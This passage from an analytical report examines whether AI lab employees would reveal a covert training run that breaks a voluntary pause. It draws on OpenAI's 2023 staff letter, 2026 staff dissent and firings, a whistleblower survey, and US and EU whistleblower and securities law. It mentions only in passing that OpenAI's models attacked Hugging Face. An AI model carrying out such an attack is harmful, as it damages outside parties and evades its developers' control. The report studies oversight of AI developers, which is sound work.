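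Sutskever said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She said she had understood his return to be the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to a court report carried by SarkariForms.

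Neither Sutskever nor Campbell described signing the letter out of devotion to Altman. Sutskever had just voted to remove him. Campbell compared OpenAI with the place its researchers would go if it collapsed, and decided that OpenAI was better for safety. Someone who disapproved of a covert training run could likewise keep quiet because they feared that reporting it would send the lab's researchers somewhere worse for safety.

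The directors also appealed to the mission. Sutskever recalled under oath a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with it. Many staff took her answer as proof that the board had lost its judgement. Yet OpenAI had already implied in its charter that the mission could matter more than the company, by promising to stop competing with a safer project in some circumstances. If most staff thought in 2023 that the mission could not survive without the company, the same belief would make it easy to excuse a covert training run that seemed necessary to save the company.

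Some staff were clearly loyal to Altman. Fortune describes him as a popular chief executive. Two senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, resigned soon after his dismissal, before Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Their resignations are better evidence of loyalty than signing the letter on Monday, because they gave up their jobs with no guarantee of getting them back. According to a reader's summary of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki, a culture supposedly built around a mission had come to depend heavily on one person.

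### Anger at a decision nobody explained

Staff learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. At a hastily called meeting that day, at least two of them asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to The Information, which had seen a transcript. The same report describes earlier arguments among employees over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Despite these disagreements, 97% of the staff signed the same letter shortly afterwards.

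Staff may have signed the letter partly because they heard mainly from one side. SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that the board had not explained its reasons even inside the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". Shear promised to hire an independent investigator, but staff sent their ultimatum anyway.

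The board had more specific complaints than it disclosed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In May 2024, Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied outright, according to Fortune (2024). She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

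It is hard to know what staff would have done if they had seen this evidence on 17 November. They did not stage a similar revolt when Toner made her accusations public, but by then Altman had been back for six months and investors had bought the staff's shares. An employee who heard the details in time might at least have waited before signing the letter.

This explanation weakens the comparison with a covert run more than the others do. If staff signed because nobody had shown them what Altman had done wrong, they were not protecting wrongdoing they knew about. The accusation that he was "not consistently candid" gave them nothing to check, so they could rely on what they already thought of him and the board. An insider at a lab running covert training could show colleagues logs that contradicted the lab's public promise.

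### Pressure to sign

Toner offered another explanation in her 2024 interview with The TED AI Show. According to *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*, she said people had seen Altman retaliate against critics, had experienced it themselves, and were "really afraid of what might happen to them". Some employees told Business Insider they felt pressured to sign. The Irish Times reports that staff also put growing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend to change his position.

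Toner lost her board seat in the dispute, so she has a reason to think that fear decided it. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that another of her claims, that Altman lied to directors while trying to force her off the board, matches earlier newspaper reports. That makes her more credible about what happened among the directors, but it is not evidence of how many employees were afraid.

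Sutskever's precautions before the dismissal are better evidence. He sat on the board and was one of the best-known scientists in the field, yet he sent his memo about Altman only to the independent directors, in an email that disappeared after reading. He later testified that he worried about leaks and thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear. If someone of his standing felt he had to be this careful, an engineer who needed a manager's approval might well have feared being left off a list of Altman's supporters.

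Before the letter came out, many employees had posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman answered several of them with heart emojis. The pressure to sign would then have grown as signatures accumulated. With 500 signatures, the other 270 employees could go unnoticed, but once 740 had signed, the remaining 30 would have been easy to pick out. Altman's return also looked likely by then, so they would have had to think about working for him afterwards.

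An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of staff strongly want Altman back and sign at once. Another 40% sign once 25% of staff have signed, and a further 27% sign once the total reaches 70%, because they don't want to stand out. The total rises from 30% to 70% and then to 97%, although fewer than a third of staff feel strongly. If only 20% signed at the start, nobody else would follow and the letter would fail.

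The real signatures probably depended less on imitation than those in the example. Many people had already supported Altman publicly on Saturday, and some who signed late on Monday may have been asleep when the letter began to circulate. But the example shows why 97% of staff signing the letter doesn't mean that 97% shared the same opinion.

The four motives can't be separated cleanly, because all of them gave people a reason to sign in those five days, and one person could have felt all four. Money and fear for the company's survival are the best supported, since signers have named both. Anger helps explain how quickly people signed, and pressure probably mattered most for those who signed last.

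### What some signers did later

A signature on the letter could hide serious doubts about Altman. The clearest examples are Sutskever and Murati, who had both helped to build the case against him but signed the letter demanding his return three days after his dismissal. Sutskever told the court that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from her.

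Neither Sutskever nor Murati seems to have decided that the complaints about Altman were false. In court in 2026, Sutskever confirmed that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both left OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever said he left because he had a new vision better suited to a new company, so his departure is not clear evidence of a protest over safety.

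Campbell's departure is closer to one. She testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products during her time there, and that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She left at the end of 2024, after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News. About half of her team also left rather than take other jobs at OpenAI. She had signed the letter to keep OpenAI's researchers together for the sake of safety, and a year later she concluded that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the kind of work her team had done.

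Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company for putting products ahead of safety. It is not clear whether he signed the letter, so his resignation can't be counted as a signer's change of mind. After that month's departures, Fortune (2024) pointed out that dozens of people still worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and asked whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns and felt able to say so.

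The June 2024 open letter that Kokotajlo signed gives a partial answer. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed it, some anonymously, compared with 747 who signed the letter supporting Altman. Unlike Altman's supporters, the June signers had no job offer from Microsoft, no pending share sale to protect and no large group of co-signers to hide among. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which idealistic employees speak out and the company responds by eliminating their team in a reorganisation.

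Sutskever and Murati gave their fullest accounts under oath, when lawyers questioned them in a lawsuit. Neither had volunteered this much detail to the public in the years after the dismissal. If insiders at AI companies generally behave this way, a verifier might learn more by interviewing staff about a pause than by waiting for somebody to come forward. An employee who would never start a report might still be unwilling to lie when asked a direct question. Baker and colleagues propose interviews, among other methods.

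### What the letter implies about a broken pause

The letter supports the view that staff would stay silent about a broken pause. Like Altman's dismissal, a report that OpenAI had broken a pause would threaten the value of the staff's equity, their jobs and a company they thought the world needed. In 2023 nearly all of them sided with the company within three days, against the directors whose job was to oversee it, even though those directors had said they could not rely on what Altman told them. Employees who had doubts about Altman still signed, including the two people who had done the most to document his conduct.

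Sutskever's memo to the board is also the closest thing in OpenAI's public history to an insider reporting misconduct by its leaders. It didn't concern a broken pause, and much of it relied on what Murati had told him rather than what he had seen. But he secretly gathered evidence, took it to the directors and persuaded them to act. Within a week Altman was back, and Sutskever and two of the three directors who had received the memo had lost their seats. An insider later considering whether to report a covert run to OpenAI's board would know how that ended. So would the directors, who might hesitate to act on a report if they expected most of the staff to demand their resignation.

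However, signing the letter was very different from hiding a violation. Nobody asked the signers to keep a secret or deceive the public. They signed openly with hundreds of colleagues, and they had a promise of work if the company collapsed. Rivals also wanted them, and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of any researcher who left. Very few signers had to give anything up. An insider on a covert team would have no such safety if they reported the run, or if they helped conceal it, since they could face legal trouble if somebody else exposed it.

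Reporting a broken pause also takes fewer people than defeating the board did. The staff could defeat the board because most of them signed the November 2023 letter, and the roughly 23 who didn't sign made no difference. For a report, one person refusing to go along can be enough. If OpenAI had picked a covert team of 30 at random from its 770 staff, the chance of including at least one of those 23 would have been about 60%. With a team of 100, it would have been about 96%.

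That calculation's assumptions favor the view that someone would talk. Some of the 23 who didn't sign may have been on leave or had reasons unrelated to Altman, and declining to sign a letter takes much less courage than revealing a company's secrets. A company also would not pick its team at random, and its managers could have used the list of signatures to choose. Each additional insider adds less to the chance of a report when staff share a loyalty, and that loyalty was unusually visible at OpenAI that week.

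But Sutskever and Murati would have passed that test, since both signed. So would Campbell, who later testified for Musk's side. A manager who staffed a covert run from the list of signers would have chosen some people who privately thought Altman was dishonest or safety was losing ground, and one of them could have decided to report the run after months of working on it. The letter is a poor guide to what individual signers would do later, partly because so many of them had the same reasons to sign.

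The letter supports the claim that staff at an AI company can unite very quickly behind its leaders when their shares, their jobs and their idea of the mission all favour the same side. A broken pause might not produce that agreement. Exposure would still threaten shares and jobs, but employees who saw the pause as part of the mission would have a reason to oppose the leaders, which hardly anyone seemed to have in 2023. If news of a covert training run spread inside the company, staff could also threaten to quit unless it stopped. That threat forced out three directors in 2023, and it would work against executives too if enough people were willing to make it.

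OpenAI's workforce has also changed, and at most about a fifth of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 could have signed the letter. Even in 2023, people who knew the staff well misjudged them. Sutskever, who had worked at OpenAI since it was founded, testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal.

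## What staff dissent in 2026 shows

In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive within three days, but in 2026 some openly opposed their leaders. Several donated to opponents of a political fund that the company's president supported, and three safety researchers who had publicly voiced alarm lost their jobs. Whether this dissent makes staff more likely to report a broken pause depends on who the dissenters were and what they risked.

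### The dispute over Brockman's political fund

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. It backs candidates who favour the AI industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and the fund said they would give another $25 million in 2026.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to the fund. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. OpenAI then dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. On 1 June, it said in a post that no outside political group represented its views. Ten days later,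 Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff for this. They probably deserve some of the credit, but the second donation was due in the first quarter, so it was already late when they met Lehane. The fund also kept the first $25 million. By October, it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

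Some employees went further and funded a rival to Brockman's super PAC. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter his. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. His donations to political causes totaled at least $428,000, about a fifth of what the insider in the earlier example would lose by reporting a covert run. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

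Few people would spend that much on a principle, and seven donors are fewer than one in 500 of OpenAI's staff. Others gave directly to candidates: people who listed OpenAI as their employer contributed about $220,000 to three who favoured regulation. But none of the donors broke a company rule. OpenAI wrote in its June post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, that employees were free to donate in a personal capacity. Similar donations at Anthropic were not dissent, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made them too. He gave $1 million to Public First, a fund that favours AI safety rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

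The dispute also showed how readily employees critical of OpenAI could accept its word. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who gave $5,000 to Guardrails Alliance, had said he was happy with the June post. Yet in May the head of a group affiliated with Leading the Future had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. The newsletter Obsolete argued that OpenAI employees were "about the only people buying" the company's account. If managers told these employees that a suspicious training job fell within an exception to the pause, they might well believe it.

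The episode also suggests that staff who discovered a covert run would first try to stop it internally. Employees had raised the Illinois bill and the political fund with executives, and both times got at least part of what they wanted. If internal pressure ended a covert run, the public might never learn that the company had broken its promise.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a much larger group of more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. The signers warned that AI systems might soon improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that progress. They did not ask any company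 to slow down or stop, but wanted the ability to slow progress if needed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

An early version of the website listed 1,171 signers, and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later counted 1,386. Mowshowitz quotes her guess that this was about 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models. That would put their combined staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000, depending heavily on how many people at Google and Meta one counts. If her guess is right, about nine in ten did not sign, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter.

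Staff who signed the letter were not defying their employers either. The signers included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Pachocki had resigned soon after the board dismissed Altman in 2023, so signing did not separate OpenAI's critics from its loyalists. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies endorsed the letter's idea in statements to CNN. Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

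The letter's wording made it easy to sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), praises it for separating preparation for a slowdown from a decision to start one. People could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or whether it was time to act, and the signers' views differed widely. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for a slowdown should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

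The letter is also compatible with the racing belief. Its signers wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and called for coordination. Someone who agrees with Gao might strongly support a pause that binds every developer and still see little point in one that binds only OpenAI. If OpenAI secretly broke a pause of its own, that person could regret the lie without thinking the training made the world less safe.

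But a coordinated pause needs companies to believe each other, and a secret breach would damage that trust. Karl Koch, founder of the Berlin non-profit the AI Whistleblower Initiative, said in a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, that he had first thought of AI developers as players in a repeated game. They would like to trust each other's statements about speed and safety, but cannot cooperate for long if they can't tell whether the others keep their promises. A signer who agrees has a reason to report even a breach of a unilateral pause, because rivals would otherwise keep trusting a company that cheats. The letter does not show how many signers think this way.

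### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem before answering. Both had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

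The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information claimed that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what happened next. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

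OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told the broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

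The three say that these reasons are a pretext, that nobody gave them a written explanation, and that they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Greenblatt also denies being the source of the leak. Each of the three gives a different account of what OpenAI told them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
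| Korbak | Communicated with outsiders, including METR, through unapproved channels | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared | The dismissals were not about raising safety concerns |
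| Wang | Repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

Both accounts are plausible. The design of a new model is worth a great deal to a rival, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that could either clear or incriminate an employee. Mowshowitz, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal might have legal and ethical grounds not to publish them. But all three employees had recently expressed alarm in public, and two had pressed for safety measures that could slow the company down or expose more of its work. Balesni had argued inside the company for an industry agreement not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Korbak had complained that METR would not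 get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. Balesni said part of him wished it had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The dismissals may affect future insiders in much the same way whichever account is right. An engineer who wanted to tell METR about a covert run would probably use an encrypted app and delete the messages, and would now expect OpenAI to treat both as suspicious. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but at least some staff probably felt that way after seeing security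 guards escort a colleague out. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI was punishing unapproved contact with outside safety groups just as the industry was starting to invite those groups in.

The remaining staff also responded very differently than they had in 2023. Former employees criticised the dismissals, but Mowshowitz wrote soon afterwards that people still at OpenAI had not commented at all. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", but nothing like the 2023 letter supporting Altman followed. Some staff may have believed the company or felt that they knew too little to judge. But most of the staff signed the 2023 letter despite knowing too little, and they had shares to protect then, while supporting three dismissed colleagues offered no similar financial benefit.

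### What has happened since the dismissals

The dispute was still unresolved in reports published up to late November. OpenAI had not said publicly what information it believed the three had mishandled, and the three could not easily prove what their deleted messages had contained. Constantin reports that on 29 October, the twenty House Democrats who asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

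In their October letter to OpenAI's board and safety leaders, the researchers worried that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and on 16 November it signed agreements for METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but writes that they fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

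Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months who can talk to its researchers. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee who told Apollo about a covert run would therefore have an informed listener, but the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

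Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Anthropic, the main rival of her former employer, announced an agreement in October that might reduce that fear among its staff. METR's staff are to have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, which told its employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. If talking to METR is part of the job, a manager can't easily treat the conversation itself as disloyal. But Korbak also thought that it was part of his job, so the exact limits on what staff may say will matter a great deal.

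### Opinions, secrets and the people who run the training

Nearly all the dissent of 2026 was opinion that people gave under their own names. The donors, the signers and the three dismissed researchers told the public what they thought about AI policy or the company's conduct, and none of them claimed to be revealing a hidden violation. Reporting a broken pause would mean disclosing a secret, which someone comfortable with stating opinions publicly may be unwilling to do. Someone who would quietly send documents to a journalist, meanwhile, has good reason not to attract attention by signing letters.

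Leaks may therefore be better evidence than letters of whether staff would report a broken pause, and OpenAI had several in 2026. An employee described the May meeting to Transformer, and somebody gave Brockman's June message to the New York Times. The article about Astra is closer to a report of a covert run, because it concerned what the Wall Street Journal calls one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. If the source was an employee, that person risked dismissal to reveal how OpenAI built a model, and may still work there. The article is probably the best evidence from 2026 that someone would report a broken pause.

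However, nobody outside knows why the source spoke, or whether they worked at OpenAI. Pachocki publicly called the article "confused", and most readers had no way to tell whether he was right. A company accused of a covert run could answer a technical leak in the same way. Leaks can also be slow. Brockman wrote his message around 11 June and sent it to staff, but the New York Times did not report it until 30 September, more than three and a half months later. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so a leak that slow would have come long after it ended.

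A covert run would mainly need engineers who train models and manage computing clusters, and most of the known dissenters also held other jobs. The Guardrails Alliance donors whom Fearn describes studied AI's harms or alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend, and the dismissed researchers all worked on safety. Safety staff might still discover a covert run, since they receive some of the monitoring alerts. But OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and Balesni, who had recently helped investigate what its agents had done, removed two people who would have known what to look for. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed that some people who train models are concerned too, though Anthropic's researchers have fewer public disputes by which to judge their employer.

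Staff well beyond the safety teams signed the letter, but this is less reassuring than it seems. If 9% of training engineers had signed, a covert team of 30 picked at random would have a 94% chance of including at least one signer. If only 2% had signed, the chance would be 45%. But that signer might be someone like Pachocki or Chen, research leaders who would be more likely to approve a covert run than to discover one. A company could also staff the run entirely with signers who thought it was a mistake for one company to stop alone.

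### What lab staff say about reporting channels

Surveys could show more than public dissent does, because staff can answer them anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed employees of frontier AI companies, and Koch described the early results in his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The organisation sent separate links for each company through its network and invited responses publicly. It did not collect names or contact details.

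Koch paraphrased most of the questions, so the exact wording behind these results is uncertain:

| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal whistleblowing policy | 55% worked at a company that claimed to have one but did not know that it existed |
| Outside support | Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers |
| Government | All had little or no confidence that it would understand their concern or act on it |
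| Their own judgement | About half had low confidence in their ability to assess risks |
| Openness | All wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies |

The sample does not represent all lab staff. People who answer a survey from a whistleblowing organisation probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, and the unanimous answers suggest that few responded. Awareness was low even in this group, and colleagues with less interest in whistleblowing probably know even less. The unanimous support for publishing policies is less striking, because the organisation was campaigning for that.

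The result on judgement is the most relevant to a broken pause. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and feared turning a minor issue into a major crisis. An engineer willing to report a violation might see an unexpected training job during a pause and say nothing, assuming that somebody had approved it.

Respondents also doubted that anyone would listen. One said they would not try to contact the government without knowing the right person or agency, and another expected that using the company's official channels would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Some thought going straight to a journalist was their only option. This belief could make a public report more likely than the low confidence in government suggests, but it would also lead people to take the riskiest route without advice.

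Koch said he knew of at least one frontier company whose misuse monitoring had been broken for three to four weeks after a major release. He did not name the company or explain how he knew, but such information would normally come from an insider. This suggests that some staff will tell an outsider they trust about a failure their employer has not disclosed, even if the details never reach the public.

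The results Koch described show whether staff know how to report and expect a response, but do not measure how many would report a covert run. The interview also took place before the attack on Hugging Face, the pauses and the dismissals. Staff probably know more about reporting channels now, but some of what they have learned may have made them more cautious. Korbak still wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors, so that people know in advance which conversations could get them fired.

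## Whether rewards and legal protection could change the decision

An insider who reports a broken pause may have no legal protection, because most US whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct. A voluntary pause is only a promise, so a developer that secretly resumes training may not have violated any statute.

### When the law protects a report

California's law matters most, since most leading US developers have their headquarters there. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the state's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. It does not protect someone who reports a danger that no law forbids. Federal trade secret law similarly allows people to reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of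 law. An insider who described a covert run that broke no law could therefore lose their job and face a lawsuit.

SB 53, a California AI safety law in force since January 2026, goes further. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects certain employees who report either a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not list journalists or outside verifiers such as METR.

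The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An OpenAI insider in August 2026 could therefore have pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, but would also have needed reason to believe that further training risked something far worse. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents AI labs had recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

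It would probably be easier to report a violation of SB 53. The act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to have stopped training for safety reasons while training continued could well be in violation. But if executives meant to keep the pause when they announced it and changed their minds a week later, the announcement was true when they made it. The clearest violation would then come when they next told somebody that the pause was still in place.

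SB 53 also leaves many people out. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a subset that LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls unclearly defined. It doesn't protect outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who runs training jobs might not qualify. But if the company violated SB 53 by lying about the pause, that engineer could rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees in any role who report a violation of law. Independent contractors would have much less protection.

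The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The act does not require them to send a summary to an officer or director whom the report accuses, which would help if executives had ordered the training run.

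The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Since August 2026, it has applied to reports of violations of the EU AI Act. In limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act, it also protects people who go to the press. However, the AI Act does not require a developer to keep a voluntary pause. For the directive to cover a report of a covert run, the developer would have to violate the Act in some other way, such as by giving the European Commission false information. It is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

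The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, fits a broken pause better. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the bill would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. An insider could argue that the company acknowledged the danger when it announced the pause, and failed to respond to it by secretly resuming training. The company might reply that it had since fixed the fault.

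This test is easier to meet than SB 53's. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used the same phrase for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The insider would need only a reasonable belief. Still, Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

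The bill was still pending in early November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups back the bill and that it falls under the Senate's health and labour committee. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to introduce the protections again.

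Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that AI companies should not be allowed to stop staff from telling the government about conduct that violates the company's public commitments. An insider would then need to show only that the company had broken a public commitment, without having to argue about how dangerous the training was. Grassley's bill, which Wilson and colleagues support, does not list broken commitments as a separate ground for protection.

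### When a false statement misleads investors

A lie about a pause could also be securities fraud. A company commits fraud if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also covers private companies, so it would apply if a developer misled investors buying staff shares in a tender offer.

OpenAI whistleblowers have already used a version of this argument. According to Wilson and colleagues, their 2024 complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues note that with this approach, staff at a company that made no commitments would have nothing to report. That would not matter for a broken pause, because the company has made a specific public promise.

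Materiality would be harder to show, especially for a pause as short as OpenAI's in September. Silence would also be harder to challenge than a lie, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main antifraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth. If a company broke its pause and said nothing more about it, lawyers would have to argue over whether the original announcement had become misleading.

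Two federal laws protect people who report securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies, even if they tell only a supervisor. It should now cover Anthropic's employees, but OpenAI was still private in the latest reports. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report to the SEC and offers them money.

### How large an award would have to be

Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower who gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case can receive 10–30% of the money it collects. The insider in the earlier example expected to lose $2.2 million by reporting. With a 20% chance of being paid, they would need an award of at least $11 million to break even. The SEC would have to collect about $37 million to produce that award at a 30% rate, or $110 million at 10%.

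In general, if *L* is the expected loss, *r* the chance of payment and *s* the whistleblower's share, the penalty must be at least *L*/(*rs*). The table keeps the 20% chance and changes the insider's situation:

| Case | Expected loss | Award needed | Penalty needed at a 30% share | Penalty needed at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2.2m | $11m | $37m | $110m |
| Secret report, with a 10% chance of dismissal | $1.24m | $6.2m | $21m | $62m |
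| Vesting continues after dismissal | $1.0m | $5m | $17m | $50m |
| Share price falls by 40% | $2.9m | $14.5m | $48m | $145m |

A 20% chance of payment is far above the average for people who send tips to the SEC. The agency received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, although the awards were mostly for tips from earlier years. An engineer with records of a covert run would have much better odds than the typical tipster, but nobody knows how much better.

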